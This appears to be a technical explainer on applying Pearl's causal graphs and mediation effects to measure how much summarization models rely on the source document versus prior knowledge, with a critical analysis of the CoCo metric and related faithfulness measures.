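# Measuring how much a generative model relies on prior knowledge and how much on its input, with Pearl's causal graphs

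## Causal graphs, the do-operator, and total, direct and indirect effects

A generative model's output depends on its input, such as a document, an image or a retrieved passage, and on the prior knowledge stored in its weights during training. To measure how much each contributes, several research groups have used the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the definitions of total, direct and indirect effects that he and a few epidemiologists developed for questions about drugs, smoking and hiring.

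A model's summary of a news article can include correct facts that aren't in the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reproduce an article on asylum seekers in which a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament. The text-generation model BART began its summary with "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries by hand and found that about 30 percent had no support in the source. Of the unsupported entities, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

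The name "Jean-Claude" depended on the article as well as on training. The article supplied the surname and the setting, and without them BART would hardly have produced a sentence about Juncker.

The way a language model computes its output explains why the two contributions are hard to pull apart. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its weights are a large collection of numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. They define a function which takes the input $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and returns a score, or logit, $\ell_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

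$$p(y_t = v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\ell_{v'}}}$$

The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Every logit depends on the weights and the input together, and the calculation doesn't separate their contributions.

One approach is to compare a word's probability with and without the document. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) uses a language model to compute how likely a continuation is regardless of the source. Cao and colleagues call an entity's probability without the document its prior and its probability with the document its posterior. However, they take the two probabilities from differently trained models, so the weights change along with the input, and the difference is not the effect of the document alone. Specifying exactly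 which change would isolate that effect requires some formal tools.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) write each equation as $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the variable's parents, meaning its direct causes inside the model, and $u_i$ is the noise term, which stands for whatever acts on the variable from outside. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. The equation uses an arrow instead of an equals sign because the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. A causal graph shows the model as a diagram, with an arrow from each parent to the variable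 it affects, and leaves out the form of the functions.

Their smallest example is a game with two dice, $U_1$ and $U_2$. A player sees only the sum, $X \leftarrow U_1 + U_2$, and the difference, $Y \leftarrow U_1 - U_2$. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference is certainly 0. Without that information, the chance of a zero difference is 1/6. So $X$ is very informative about $Y$ but has no effect on it. If somebody announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the announcement doesn't change the dice, and the chance of a zero difference is still 1/6.

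Pearl writes $do(X = 2)$ for setting $X$ to 2 from outside. This intervention replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows into $X$. In the dice game, $P(Y=0 \mid X=2) = 1$, while $P(Y=0 \mid do(X=2)) = 1/6$. The dice are confounders here, common causes that make two variables move together even though neither affects the other.

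A confounder can make a harmful drug look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people nearly always have hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to people with hypertension, and resistance improves the odds of survival. Among those who take the drug, 74 percent survive, against 32 percent of the others. But if everyone had to take it, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody could, 40 percent would. The observed difference is a gain of 42 percentage points, while the difference under intervention is a loss of 15, because the people who took the drug were mostly resistant.

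An analyst who cannot run that experiment can still work out its result in this case, since resistance influences prescribing only through the symptom. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a variable $Z$ that accounts for all the confounding:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

In the invented population, 23.75 percent of people have the symptom. If treated, all of them survive, as do 1.64 percent of people without it, so the sum is $1 \times 0.2375 + 0.0164 \times 0.7625 = 0.25$, which matches the experiment. This is an example of what statisticians call identification, which means showing that a causal quantity follows from the available data under stated assumptions. The assumption here is that there is no other confounding between the drug and survival. Pearl points out that for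 a graph of this kind with just three variables, the data can neither support nor refute that assumption, so the answer depends entirely on the graph.

The graph for a summarizer has an arrow from the document to the output, an arrow from the weights to the output, and an arrow from the training text to the weights. If a researcher only collects articles and their summaries, events in the world act as a confounder. The same events shaped both the article and the training text, so a summary may agree with its article because the fact was already in the weights. The intervention $do(X = x^*)$ removes this confounding by replacing the article with a reference input $x^*$, such as an empty page, so the events that shaped the article no longer affect the input. Unlike a doctor treating patients, the experimenter can intervene exactly and as often as needed, because he or she chooses the input.

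### The three levels of Pearl's hierarchy

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. He usually illustrates them with aspirin, and we can ask the same three kinds of question about the summarizer.

| Level | Notation | About a headache | About the summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid x)$ | How common is relief among people who took aspirin? | How often do summaries of articles naming "Mr Juncker" contain "Jean-Claude"? |
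| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | How often would they contain it if someone blanked out the articles? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would this one summary have contained it without its article? |

In counterfactual notation, $y_x$ is the outcome under a value $x$ that did not occur, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the values that did occur. A counterfactual question is about one past case and changes only the cause. In the invented drug population, one can ask whether the drug would have saved the people who went untreated and died, who make up 48.3 percent of the population. To answer, Bareinboim and colleagues keep only the settings of the outside factors that fit what happened, set the drug equation to "taken", and recompute survival. Only the resistant people in this group would have lived.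 They are 1.05 percent of the population, so the drug would have saved about 2 percent of the group ($0.0105 / 0.483$). Of the untreated people who survived, roughly 89 percent would have died on the drug. The doctors in this example were therefore prescribing fairly well, which cannot be seen from the average loss of 15 points.

No trial could have produced those two figures, because it would have to give the drug to people who had already died. Pearl claims more generally that information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. Observational data do not determine what an intervention would do, and experiments do not determine what would have happened to someone under a treatment they did not receive. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this. If one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level determines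 everything at a higher level is zero. They give an example of an exception, a model in which $Y$ copies $X$ with no noise of its own, where experiments do determine the counterfactuals. This exception is somewhat relevant to computer programs, though a model that samples its text at random does have a noise term.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A cause can affect an outcome through more than one path. A classic example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also increases the risk of thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancies. Pregnancy is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In a language model, the words already written are mediators. The article affects the choice of "Jean-Claude" directly, because the model processes the article when it makes that choice. It also has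 an indirect effect through "European Commission President", which the model wrote just before under the article's influence and now processes too.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate these routes in epidemiology and defined a quantity they called the pure direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, kept the definition, renamed the quantity the natural direct effect and defined a set of related effects. Here $X$ is the cause, $Z$ is the mediator and $Y$ is the outcome. $Y_x$ and $Z_x$ are the values $Y$ and $Z$ take under $do(X=x)$, and $Y_{xz}$ is the value $Y$ takes under $do(X=x, Z=z)$. $E$ denotes an average over cases, and $x^*$ is the reference value of $X$.

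The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause goes from its reference value to its actual value and everything downstream responds:

$$TE = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

For the controlled direct effect the experimenter chooses a value $z$, holds the mediator there in both conditions, and changes only the cause:

$$CDE(z) = E(Y_{xz}) - E(Y_{x^*z})$$

Comparing the probability of the next token with and without the document, while keeping the preceding words the same, measures a direct effect of the document. It does not measure the total effect, because it leaves out the document's influence through those words.

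The natural direct effect also changes the cause and holds the mediator still, but it lets each case supply its own value, the one the mediator had under the reference:

$$NDE = E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The natural indirect effect does the reverse. The cause stays at its reference value, and the mediator moves to where the actual value would have put it:

$$NIE = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

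Pearl illustrates natural direct and indirect effects with sex discrimination in hiring, where qualifications are the mediator and male applicants are the reference group. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as women's. The natural indirect effect is the change in that rate if men had women's qualifications. Pearl notes that American courts ask about the direct effect, since they ask whether the employer would have done the same if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else had been equal.

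Last comes the total indirect effect, which is what remains of the total after subtracting the natural direct effect:

$$TIE = TE - NDE = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}})$$

Here the mediator moves from its reference value to its actual one while the cause already has its actual value. Terminology varies and can mislead. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) calls this effect the "natural indirect effect". Under that definition, direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, but under Pearl's definition they need not.

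### The aspirin patient

In Pearl's example, a treatment causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated. The treatment works only with aspirin. Let $X = 1$ mean treatment, $Z = 1$ aspirin and $Y = 1$ recovery. The equations are $Z = X$ and $Y = XZ$, and the reference is no treatment, $X = 0$.

With treatment, the patient takes aspirin and recovers. Without treatment, the patient does neither, so the total effect is 1. To find the natural direct effect, we treat the patient but keep aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. The patient does not recover, so this effect is 0. To find the natural indirect effect, we withhold treatment but give the aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment. The patient again does not recover, so this effect is also 0, even though the total effect is 1.

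A slightly more general model accounts for the cure. Let $Z = cX$ and $Y = aX + bZ + dXZ$, where $X$ changes from 0 to 1. The coefficient $d$ measures interaction, the extent to which the effect of one cause depends on the value of the other. In the aspirin example, $a = b = 0$ and $c = d = 1$.

| Effect | General model | Aspirin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $a + bc + dc$ | 1 |
| Natural direct | $a$ | 0 |
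| Natural indirect | $bc$ | 0 |
| Total indirect | $bc + dc$ | 1 |
| Controlled direct, mediator at $z$ | $a + dz$ | 1 at $z=1$, 0 at $z=0$ |

If $d$ is zero, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and the controlled direct effect is the same at every $z$. Otherwise, the total also contains a term $dc$ that belongs to neither route alone. The total indirect effect includes this term, so by that measure this patient's whole recovery is due to aspirin. If we instead subtract the natural indirect effect from the total, the whole recovery is due to the treatment. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other, so reporting either quantity as the contribution of a single route means choosing where to assign the interaction, whether or not the study mentions one.

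Pearl states as a general theorem that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. For the aspirin patient, the reverse indirect effect is $-1$, the loss from taking the aspirin away while treatment continues, so the total effect is $0 - (-1) = 1$. In a linear model without interaction, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl's popular writing, in which a drug activates a protein and can fight the disease only together with that protein.

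"Jean-Claude" may well be a case of the same kind, with the article and the prior knowledge as the two causes. If the model writes the name only when the article mentions Juncker and the weights also hold his first name, then blanking out the article removes the name, and so does training the model on text that never mentions Juncker. Because removing either cause removes the whole effect, the percentage each contributed is undefined until someone decides how to divide the interaction.

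### When data can identify a natural effect

A randomized trial of the treatment is enough to estimate the total effect. For the controlled direct effect, researchers must assign both treatment and aspirin. The natural direct effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how each patient would fare under treatment with the aspirin that he or she would have taken untreated. To observe this, researchers would have to leave a patient untreated, record the aspirin taken, and then treat the same patient as if the first round had never happened. Pearl calls this a major stumbling block and credits Robins and Greenland with pointing it out. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the missing step as returning each subject to the "pre-intervention state", which is usually impossible, most clearly when the outcome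 is death. Researchers can run a language model with frozen weights twice on the same text, though it is not yet clear how useful this is.

Comparing two randomized groups cannot replace observing the same patient both with and without treatment. In a hypothetical population, half the patients recover under treatment only if they take aspirin, the other half only if they don't, and nobody recovers untreated. Without treatment, half of all patients would take aspirin. A trial that randomly assigns both treatment and aspirin will find that half the treated patients recover, whether or not they take aspirin. If the patients who would take aspirin when untreated are the ones it helps, everyone would recover if treated while keeping their untreated aspirin use, so the natural direct effect is 1. If they are the other half, nobody would recover, and the effect is 0. The trial cannot determine which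 value is correct because its results are the same in both cases.

Pearl's way round this is an assumption that rules out such links between habit and response. There must be a set of background variables $W$, none of them an effect of $X$ or $Z$, such that for all $x$ and $z$

$$Y_{xz} \perp Z_{x^*} \mid W$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among patients alike in $W$, the amount of aspirin a patient would take untreated must carry no information about how that patient would respond to any combination of treatment and aspirin. Under this condition experiments identify the natural direct effect:

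$$NDE = \sum_{w,z} \left( E(Y_{xz} \mid w) - E(Y_{x^*z} \mid w) \right) P(Z_{x^*} = z \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The proof groups patients by the aspirin they would take untreated and uses each group's average response at its own level $z$. By the assumption, that average equals the one for all patients with the same $W$, which a trial that assigns both variables can measure. A trial that assigns only treatment then gives the group sizes. The result is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's behavior under the reference. Without background variables, it gives 1/2 in the invented population, which is wrong in both versions. The condition for the natural indirect effect is the same with $x$ and $x^*$ exchanged.

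Without experiments, Pearl requires in addition that the data identify each factor in the formula. In models whose noise terms are independent of one another his condition always holds, with no need for background variables. If nothing confounds the cause and the mediator either, the effects reduce to quantities that one can read off observations:

$$NDE = \sum_z \left( E(Y \mid x,z) - E(Y \mid x^*,z) \right) P(z \mid x^*)$$

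$$NIE = \sum_z E(Y \mid x^*,z) \left( P(z \mid x) - P(z \mid x^*) \right)$$

Even then, the necessary combinations have to occur. Patients like the one in Pearl's example never get the treatment without also taking aspirin, so someone would have to impose that combination.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust the independence condition. It relates a patient's outcome under one treatment to the same patient's mediator under the other, and nobody observes both. Ding and VanderWeele therefore call it fundamentally untestable. It can fail even when researchers randomize both the treatment and the mediator. Robins and Richardson construct a process in which every prediction about experiments on the graph's variables is correct, but Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect is still wrong. Pearl, by contrast, argues in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014)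 that the conditions researchers usually cite are stricter than necessary.

Independent noise terms do not help when the treatment changes a third variable, such as blood pressure, that influences both aspirin intake and recovery. The natural direct effect then depends on the patient's blood pressure both with treatment, for its influence on recovery, and without treatment, for its influence on aspirin intake. Robins and Richardson report a proof that data on these variables cannot identify the effect without further assumptions. They show two such assumptions that lead to different formulas, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

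## Scoring a summary by hiding its source document

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced a metric called CoCo (Counterfactual Consistency) in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. They run a language model twice on a finished summary, once with the source document intact and once with the relevant passages hidden, and measure how far the probability of the summary's words falls. They treat a large fall as a sign that the summary is consistent with the document.

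A summarizer learns from its training text which words tend to occur together. If "green leaves" was common in that text, it may write that phrase even when the article is about red maple leaves. Xie and colleagues call this kind of prior knowledge the language prior. Their metric rests on the hypothesis that words that depend on the document are consistent with it more often than words that depend on the prior.

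### The graph and the subtraction

The causal graph has four variables. $C$ is the fact, such as an event that a newspaper reports, $X$ is the document, $K$ is the language prior and $Y$ is the summary. Four arrows connect them:

$$C \to X, \qquad K \to X, \qquad K \to Y, \qquad X \to Y$$

A journalist needs both an event and a command of language to write an article, so two arrows point into $X$. The summarizer uses both the article and what it learned in training, so two arrows point into $Y$.

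Let $Y_{x,k}$ be the outcome with document $x$ and prior $k$. An asterisk marks an empty value, so $x^*$ means no document and $k^*$ means no prior knowledge. The obvious way to isolate the document would be to compare $Y_{x,k^*}$ with $Y_{x^*,k^*}$, but nobody can strip a summarizer of its knowledge of language and still have a summarizer. Xie and colleagues therefore start with the effect of supplying both the document and the prior, which they call the total effect:

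$$E_{total} = Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$$

Next they define the effect of the prior when there is no document:

$$E_K = Y_{x^*,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}$$

What remains after subtraction is their effect of the document:

$$E_X = E_{total} - E_K = (Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}) - (Y_{x^*,k} - Y_{x^*,k^*}) = Y_{x,k} - Y_{x^*,k}$$

The term $Y_{x^*,k^*}$, the output of a summarizer with neither a document nor any knowledge, is impossible to observe, but it occurs once in each bracket and cancels. The two remaining terms use the trained model as it is, so a researcher can compute them. The derivation follows that of Counterfactual VQA, an earlier method for answering questions about images.

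### What the difference measures

Pearl defines a total effect as the effect of changing one cause, but $E_{total}$ is the effect of changing the document and the prior together. $K$ is also not a mediator between the document and the summary. No arrow leads from $X$ to $K$, since replacing an article doesn't change the model's weights. There is therefore no path through $K$ to remove, and $E_X$ is the effect of changing the document while the prior stays fixed. It could have been defined directly, without the two quantities that precede it.

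The subtraction does match one of Pearl's quantities if we treat $C$ and $K$ as changing together and the document as the mediator. Then $E_K$ is the natural direct effect of the joint change, and $E_X$ is its total indirect effect through the document, which includes the interaction.

Some invented probabilities for a single word show how much this can matter:

| | With prior knowledge ($k$) | Without prior knowledge ($k^*$) |
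|---|---|---|
| With the document ($x$) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Without the document ($x^*$) | 0.30 | 0 |

The joint effect is 0.70. CoCo subtracts the effect of the prior first, which attributes 0.30 to the prior and 0.40 to the document. If we instead start with the effect of the document without prior knowledge, the document accounts for 0.10 and the prior for 0.60. The two divisions differ in where they put the interaction, which is $0.70 - 0.30 - 0.10 + 0 = 0.30$. CoCo assigns all of it to the document. So although Xie and colleagues describe their method as removing the effect of the language prior, the score still includes any effect the prior has only in combination with the document. If the model can produce "Jean-Claude" only with both the article and its weights, the interaction is the word's entire probability, and CoCo attributes all of it to the document.

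The true interaction may be larger than in the invented case. A network with random weights gives every word in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, whatever the document contains. If we take such a network as $k^*$, the document has no effect without prior knowledge, and all of $E_X$ is interaction.

The meaning of $k^*$ is also uncertain because the prior $K$ stands for two different things. It is the journalist's command of language in the arrow from $K$ to $X$, and what the summarizer's weights store in the arrow from $K$ to $Y$. The two resemble each other because people like the journalist wrote the training text, but erasing the weights would not affect the journalist. A more accurate graph would have two separate variables with a common cause. CoCo's value would stay the same, because the experimenter fixes both the document and the weights, but $E_{total}$ would be hard to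 interpret because it requires emptying both kinds of knowledge at once.

### The algorithm

To turn the formula into a score, Xie and colleagues take the probability of the summary's words as the outcome. The computation has four steps:

1. A part-of-speech tagger selects the key tokens $Y'$ of the summary, mainly words such as nouns and verbs. Conjunctions and symbols usually have high probabilities in any case and would otherwise dominate the average.
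2. The software masks the parts of the document that are relevant to the key tokens. The result is the masked document $X'$.
3. A scoring model processes the summary together with $X$ and then together with $X'$. At each key token it computes the probability of that token from the document and all the summary's earlier tokens.
4. The software averages the differences.

$$CoCo = \frac{1}{|Y'|} \sum_{y_t \in Y'} \left( \Pr(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \Pr(y_t \mid X', y_{<t}) \right)$$

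The derivation requires an empty document in the second run. But the scoring model had never summarized an empty document in training, so it gave almost zero probability to every word of the summary. The second term is then close to zero, and subtracting it removes almost nothing. Masking avoids this by leaving the model something to summarize.

The four versions mask single tokens, five-token spans with the key token in the middle, whole sentences, or the entire document. In the first three, the masked document depends on the summary. Two summaries of the same article can therefore have different reference inputs, and a difference between their scores may come partly from what the software hid.

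In both runs, the scoring model predicts each word from the same earlier words of the summary, even if it would have written different ones. CoCo therefore measures a controlled direct effect of the document on each word. If a golf report makes "Augusta" likely, and "Augusta" makes other golfing terms more likely, CoCo leaves out the report's indirect effect on those terms through "Augusta".

Using log probabilities would remove the omission in one respect. By the chain rule of probability, the sum over all tokens of $\log \Pr(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \log \Pr(y_t \mid X', y_{<t})$ equals $\log \Pr(Y \mid X) - \log \Pr(Y \mid X')$, which is the full effect of the masking on the log probability of this exact summary. CoCo averages ordinary probabilities over selected words, so the identity doesn't apply to it.

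The scoring model is also usually different from the model that wrote the summary. Xie and colleagues chose this because the writer might score its own mistakes too highly, and because a separate scorer can be used on any summary. They used BART for most of their experiments. When BART scores another system's summary, the result measures how much BART's probabilities depend on the document, not how much the other system relied on it when writing.

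### The Tiger Woods example

Xie and colleagues illustrate the CoCo metric with a news report in which Tiger Woods completes 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on a Monday. The summary reads "The American completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta on Monday". CoCo scores "Monday" at 0.6346, "Augusta" at 0.4115 and "American" at 0.0251. The report mentions the place and the day but not the golfer's nationality.

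Woods is American, so the statement is true, but it is still unfaithful because a faithful summary states only what its document supports. In *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) explicitly count additions as unfaithful even when they are correct according to world knowledge. A low CoCo value doesn't indicate whether an addition is true or false. This matters in practice because about half of the unsupported names and numbers that Cao and colleagues checked in BART's summaries were true.

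Xie and colleagues say the score is low because the decoder probably used prior knowledge to infer "American" from the name. But the name comes from the document, so if the masking hid it and the inference depended on it, the probability of "American" should have dropped considerably. The published example gives only the differences between probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. A difference of 0.025, for example, could be a fall from 0.600 to 0.575, which would show that the prior was enough for BART to predict the word without the relevant text. It could also be a fall from 0.030 to 0.005, which would not show this, because BART would have given the word a low probability in both runs.

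The same arithmetic can give faithful words a low score. If a report does call Woods an American, and the scoring model gives "American" a probability of 0.95 with the report and 0.90 without it, the difference is only 0.05, although the summary repeats what the report contains. When a document states something predictable, either the document or the prior is enough to make the word likely, so removing one changes little.

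High scores are easier to interpret. The difference for "Monday" is 0.6346, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, the word's probability after masking was at most 0.37, even though the preceding "on" suggests that a weekday may follow. BART must have relied heavily on the hidden text to predict the word.

### Agreement with human judgments

To test CoCo, Xie and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of factual consistency on three datasets. QAGS-CNN/DM has 235 machine-generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. QAGS-XSUM has 239 BART-generated summaries of articles from XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries. They also used 1,200 expert-rated summaries of 100 articles from SummEval. The strongest competing metrics were QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers from the summary with those from the document, and two versions of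 FFCI, which measure the similarity between summary and document sentences. The figures are Pearson correlations as percentages, where 100 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Metric | QAGS-CNN/DM | QAGS-XSUM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 49.18 (QuestEval) | 20.04 (FFCI) | 38.02 (FFCI) |
| CoCo, tokens masked | 55.79 | 19.02 | 42.67 |
| CoCo, five-token spans masked | 57.28 | 18.71 | 43.57 |
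| CoCo, sentences masked | 58.84 | 24.08 | 42.04 |
| CoCo, whole document masked | 55.27 | 19.57 | 41.18 |

Every version of CoCo beat the best rival on two of the datasets, but on QAGS-XSUM only the sentence-masking version did, and that result depended on the scoring model. The correlation fell to 19.83 when PEGASUS, another summarizer, replaced BART, and to 17.88 with a BERT-based summarizer, both slightly below FFCI. Even the best correlation, 24 percent, is low, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variance in the human ratings.

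Their explanation for the differences between masking levels is plausible. If the mask is too narrow, the scoring model can predict the hidden word from the surrounding text. If the mask is too wide, the probabilities of all words in the second run approach zero, as they did with the empty document.

Later tests were less favorable. Jia and colleagues reran CoCo with BART and, using sentence masking, obtained correlations of 71.7 on QAGS-CNN/DM, 16.5 on QAGS-XSUM and 39.4 on SummEval. On QAGS-XSUM, sentence masking went from the best of the four levels to the worst, while span masking went from worst to best, at 25.3. They concluded that the results vary a lot with the masking strategy. With sentence or whole-document masking, CoCo outperformed BARTScore, the summary's average log probability with the document intact, on all three datasets, which is some evidence that the second run adds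 information. With token or span masking, CoCo fell slightly below BARTScore on QAGS-CNN/DM.

Jia and colleagues' own metric uses LLaMA, a general language model not specially trained for summarization. LLaMA can compute a summary's probability without a document, so they did not use masking. The difference in the summary's probability with and without the document, used alone, correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 11.9, 20.9 and 24.9 on the same three datasets. The full metric reached 72.3, 28.3 and 56.3, mostly because of a second comparison, in which they put a copy of the summary before the document and measured how much more probable the summary became. A faithful summary should gain less, because the document already supplied its content. Removing the document is clearly not enough to make a good metric, but the weak result is not a direct test of CoCo, which also differs in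 its scoring model, choice of words and weighting.

Another test, *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), used pairs of summaries that differ by one error. People edited 200 reference summaries, introducing a single mistake each time, such as changing "homegrown" players to "foreign" ones. The instructions specified the type of error for 693 pairs, and the editors chose it freely for another 196. CoCo scored the original higher than the edited copy in 90.8 percent of the first set and 84.7 percent of the second.

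However, CoCo performed poorly when the summaries were not compared side by side. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, was 0.564 on the first set and 0.545 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. CoCo is good at detecting which of two nearly identical texts fits an article better, but no single threshold separates good summaries from bad ones across articles. Possible reasons include that the reference input changes and that some articles have more predictable summaries than others. On these pairs BARTScore did better than CoCo on both measures, so subtracting a second run brought no advantage. QAFactEval, which works by question answering, had the best AUC, about 0.71 on both sets.

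It is also somewhat unclear what agreement with human raters demonstrates. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries and compared the results with the single label that people had given each summary. The average of the sentence judgments matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. They then reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labeled "faithful", and confirmed between 50 and 89 percent of them as errors, depending on the collection.

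CoCo averages over words, so one invented name among twenty supported words lowers the score only slightly. The score will agree with the ratings of people who also give the invented name little weight. The human ratings in the QAGS datasets are averages too, because annotators judged each sentence and the dataset combines their judgments. A good correlation with those ratings is evidence that CoCo tracks how much of a summary is faithful, but weaker evidence that it would detect a single serious error.

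### Subtracting irrelevant content as well

Two years after CoCo, *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the subtraction while a model was writing. Its system, CoFactSum, is also meant to correct errors caused by irrelevant content in the document. In one example, an article reports that a cricket team was bowled out for zero and quotes a player who says that hitting a wall would have been enough for one run. In an incorrect summary, a 10-year-old boy scores one run.

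Their graph divides the document $X$ into important information $U$ and irrelevant information $R$. Both of these affect the summary $Y$, and so does the language prior $P$. No arrow leads from the prior to the document, so $P$ does not have to stand for the journalist's knowledge as well. The derivation again subtracts an unwanted effect from a joint one:

$$E_{total} - E_{bias} = (Y_{u,r,p} - Y_{u^*,r^*,p^*}) - (Y_{u^*,r,p} - Y_{u^*,r^*,p^*}) = Y_{u,r,p} - Y_{u^*,r,p}$$

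The result is the effect of the important information with the irrelevant information and the prior held fixed. It includes every interaction between the important information and the other two, so the order of subtraction matters for the same reason as in CoCo.

At each step of writing, the system ranks the document's tokens by how strongly the decoder attends to them and masks the highest-ranking ones. It also uses a second decoder, which Dong and colleagues trained to predict the summary from the low-ranking tokens and penalized for predicting it from the high-ranking ones. The system chooses words by this score:

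$$\Pr(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x; \theta) - \tilde{S}_t \left( \alpha \Pr(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x'; \theta) + \beta \Pr(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x; \theta') \right)$$

Here $x'$ is the masked document, $\theta$ are the weights of the original model, and $\theta'$ are those of the model with the second decoder. The factor $\tilde{S}_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases when a separate classifier predicts an inconsistency.

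The causal derivation gives the direction of the correction, but its size comes from tuning. The formula would require subtracting the whole second term, whereas in practice $\alpha$ was 0.05 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.15 for XSum, and $\beta$ was 0.01 and 0.15 respectively. The values have to be small because a word like "the" may have a probability of 0.98 both with and without the important content. Full subtraction would reduce its score to zero, and an odd word that gained slightly from the document would score higher. When Dong and colleagues subtracted more, factual consistency first rose and then fell, while overlap with the reference summaries declined steadily.

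A passage that gets strong attention also isn't always important. If the decoder attends strongly to the remark about the wall, the system classifies the remark as important and masks it, and so does not subtract its influence.

CoFactSum's gains over PEGASUS, the model it builds on, were moderate. Its QAFactEval score rose from 89.25 to 90.18 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 41.49 to 43.15 on XSum. An entailment-based measure rose from 39.43 to 43.48 on CNN and Daily Mail but fell from 25.29 to 24.43 on XSum. Three annotators also compared the two systems' summaries of 100 sampled articles. For factual consistency, they preferred CoFactSum in 29 percent of XSum comparisons and PEGASUS in 9 percent. On CNN and Daily Mail, they preferred CoFactSum in 17 percent and PEGASUS in 2 percent. The rest were ties.

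### Faithfulness metrics in 2025 and 2026

CoCo's results date from a time when BART was a leading summarizer, and its correlations are now mainly of historical interest. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) examined six widely used metrics, including BARTScore and several entailment metrics, which check whether the summary follows from the document, but did not include CoCo. The researchers rewrote summaries in seven ways that preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, and the scores from all six metrics changed to some degree. MiniCheck, a classifier that judges sentences one at a time, was among the most stable, but even it had trouble with logically equivalent negations.

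Current evaluations mostly check the text against the document without hiding the document. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applies an entailment model to 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports the share of sentences with an entailment probability above one half. In *HalluScan* (2026), a language model splits each answer into claims and decides which are supported. The model is instructed to use general knowledge as well as the context, so it could accept a true but unstated "American". Methods of this kind can catch unsupported claims, but they do not estimate where a claim came from, so they do not measure reliance on prior knowledge.

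A few researchers still compare runs with different documents, and they have addressed some of CoCo's weaknesses. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) studies systems that answer from retrieved documents. It replaces those documents with random ones, keeps the earlier tokens the same, and measures the distance between the two sets of next-word probabilities. In the main experiments, these probabilities come from the same model that wrote the answer. This comes closer than CoCo to measuring that model's own reliance on its input, although it still leaves out the documents' influence through earlier words.

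Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the distance reflects use of the documents. They predicted that the distance would be larger for answers written with documents than without them, and larger in summarization than in question answering. Both predictions held for all four models they tried. These tests are fairly easy, though, and a measure could pass them even if it partly reflected the wording of the documents.

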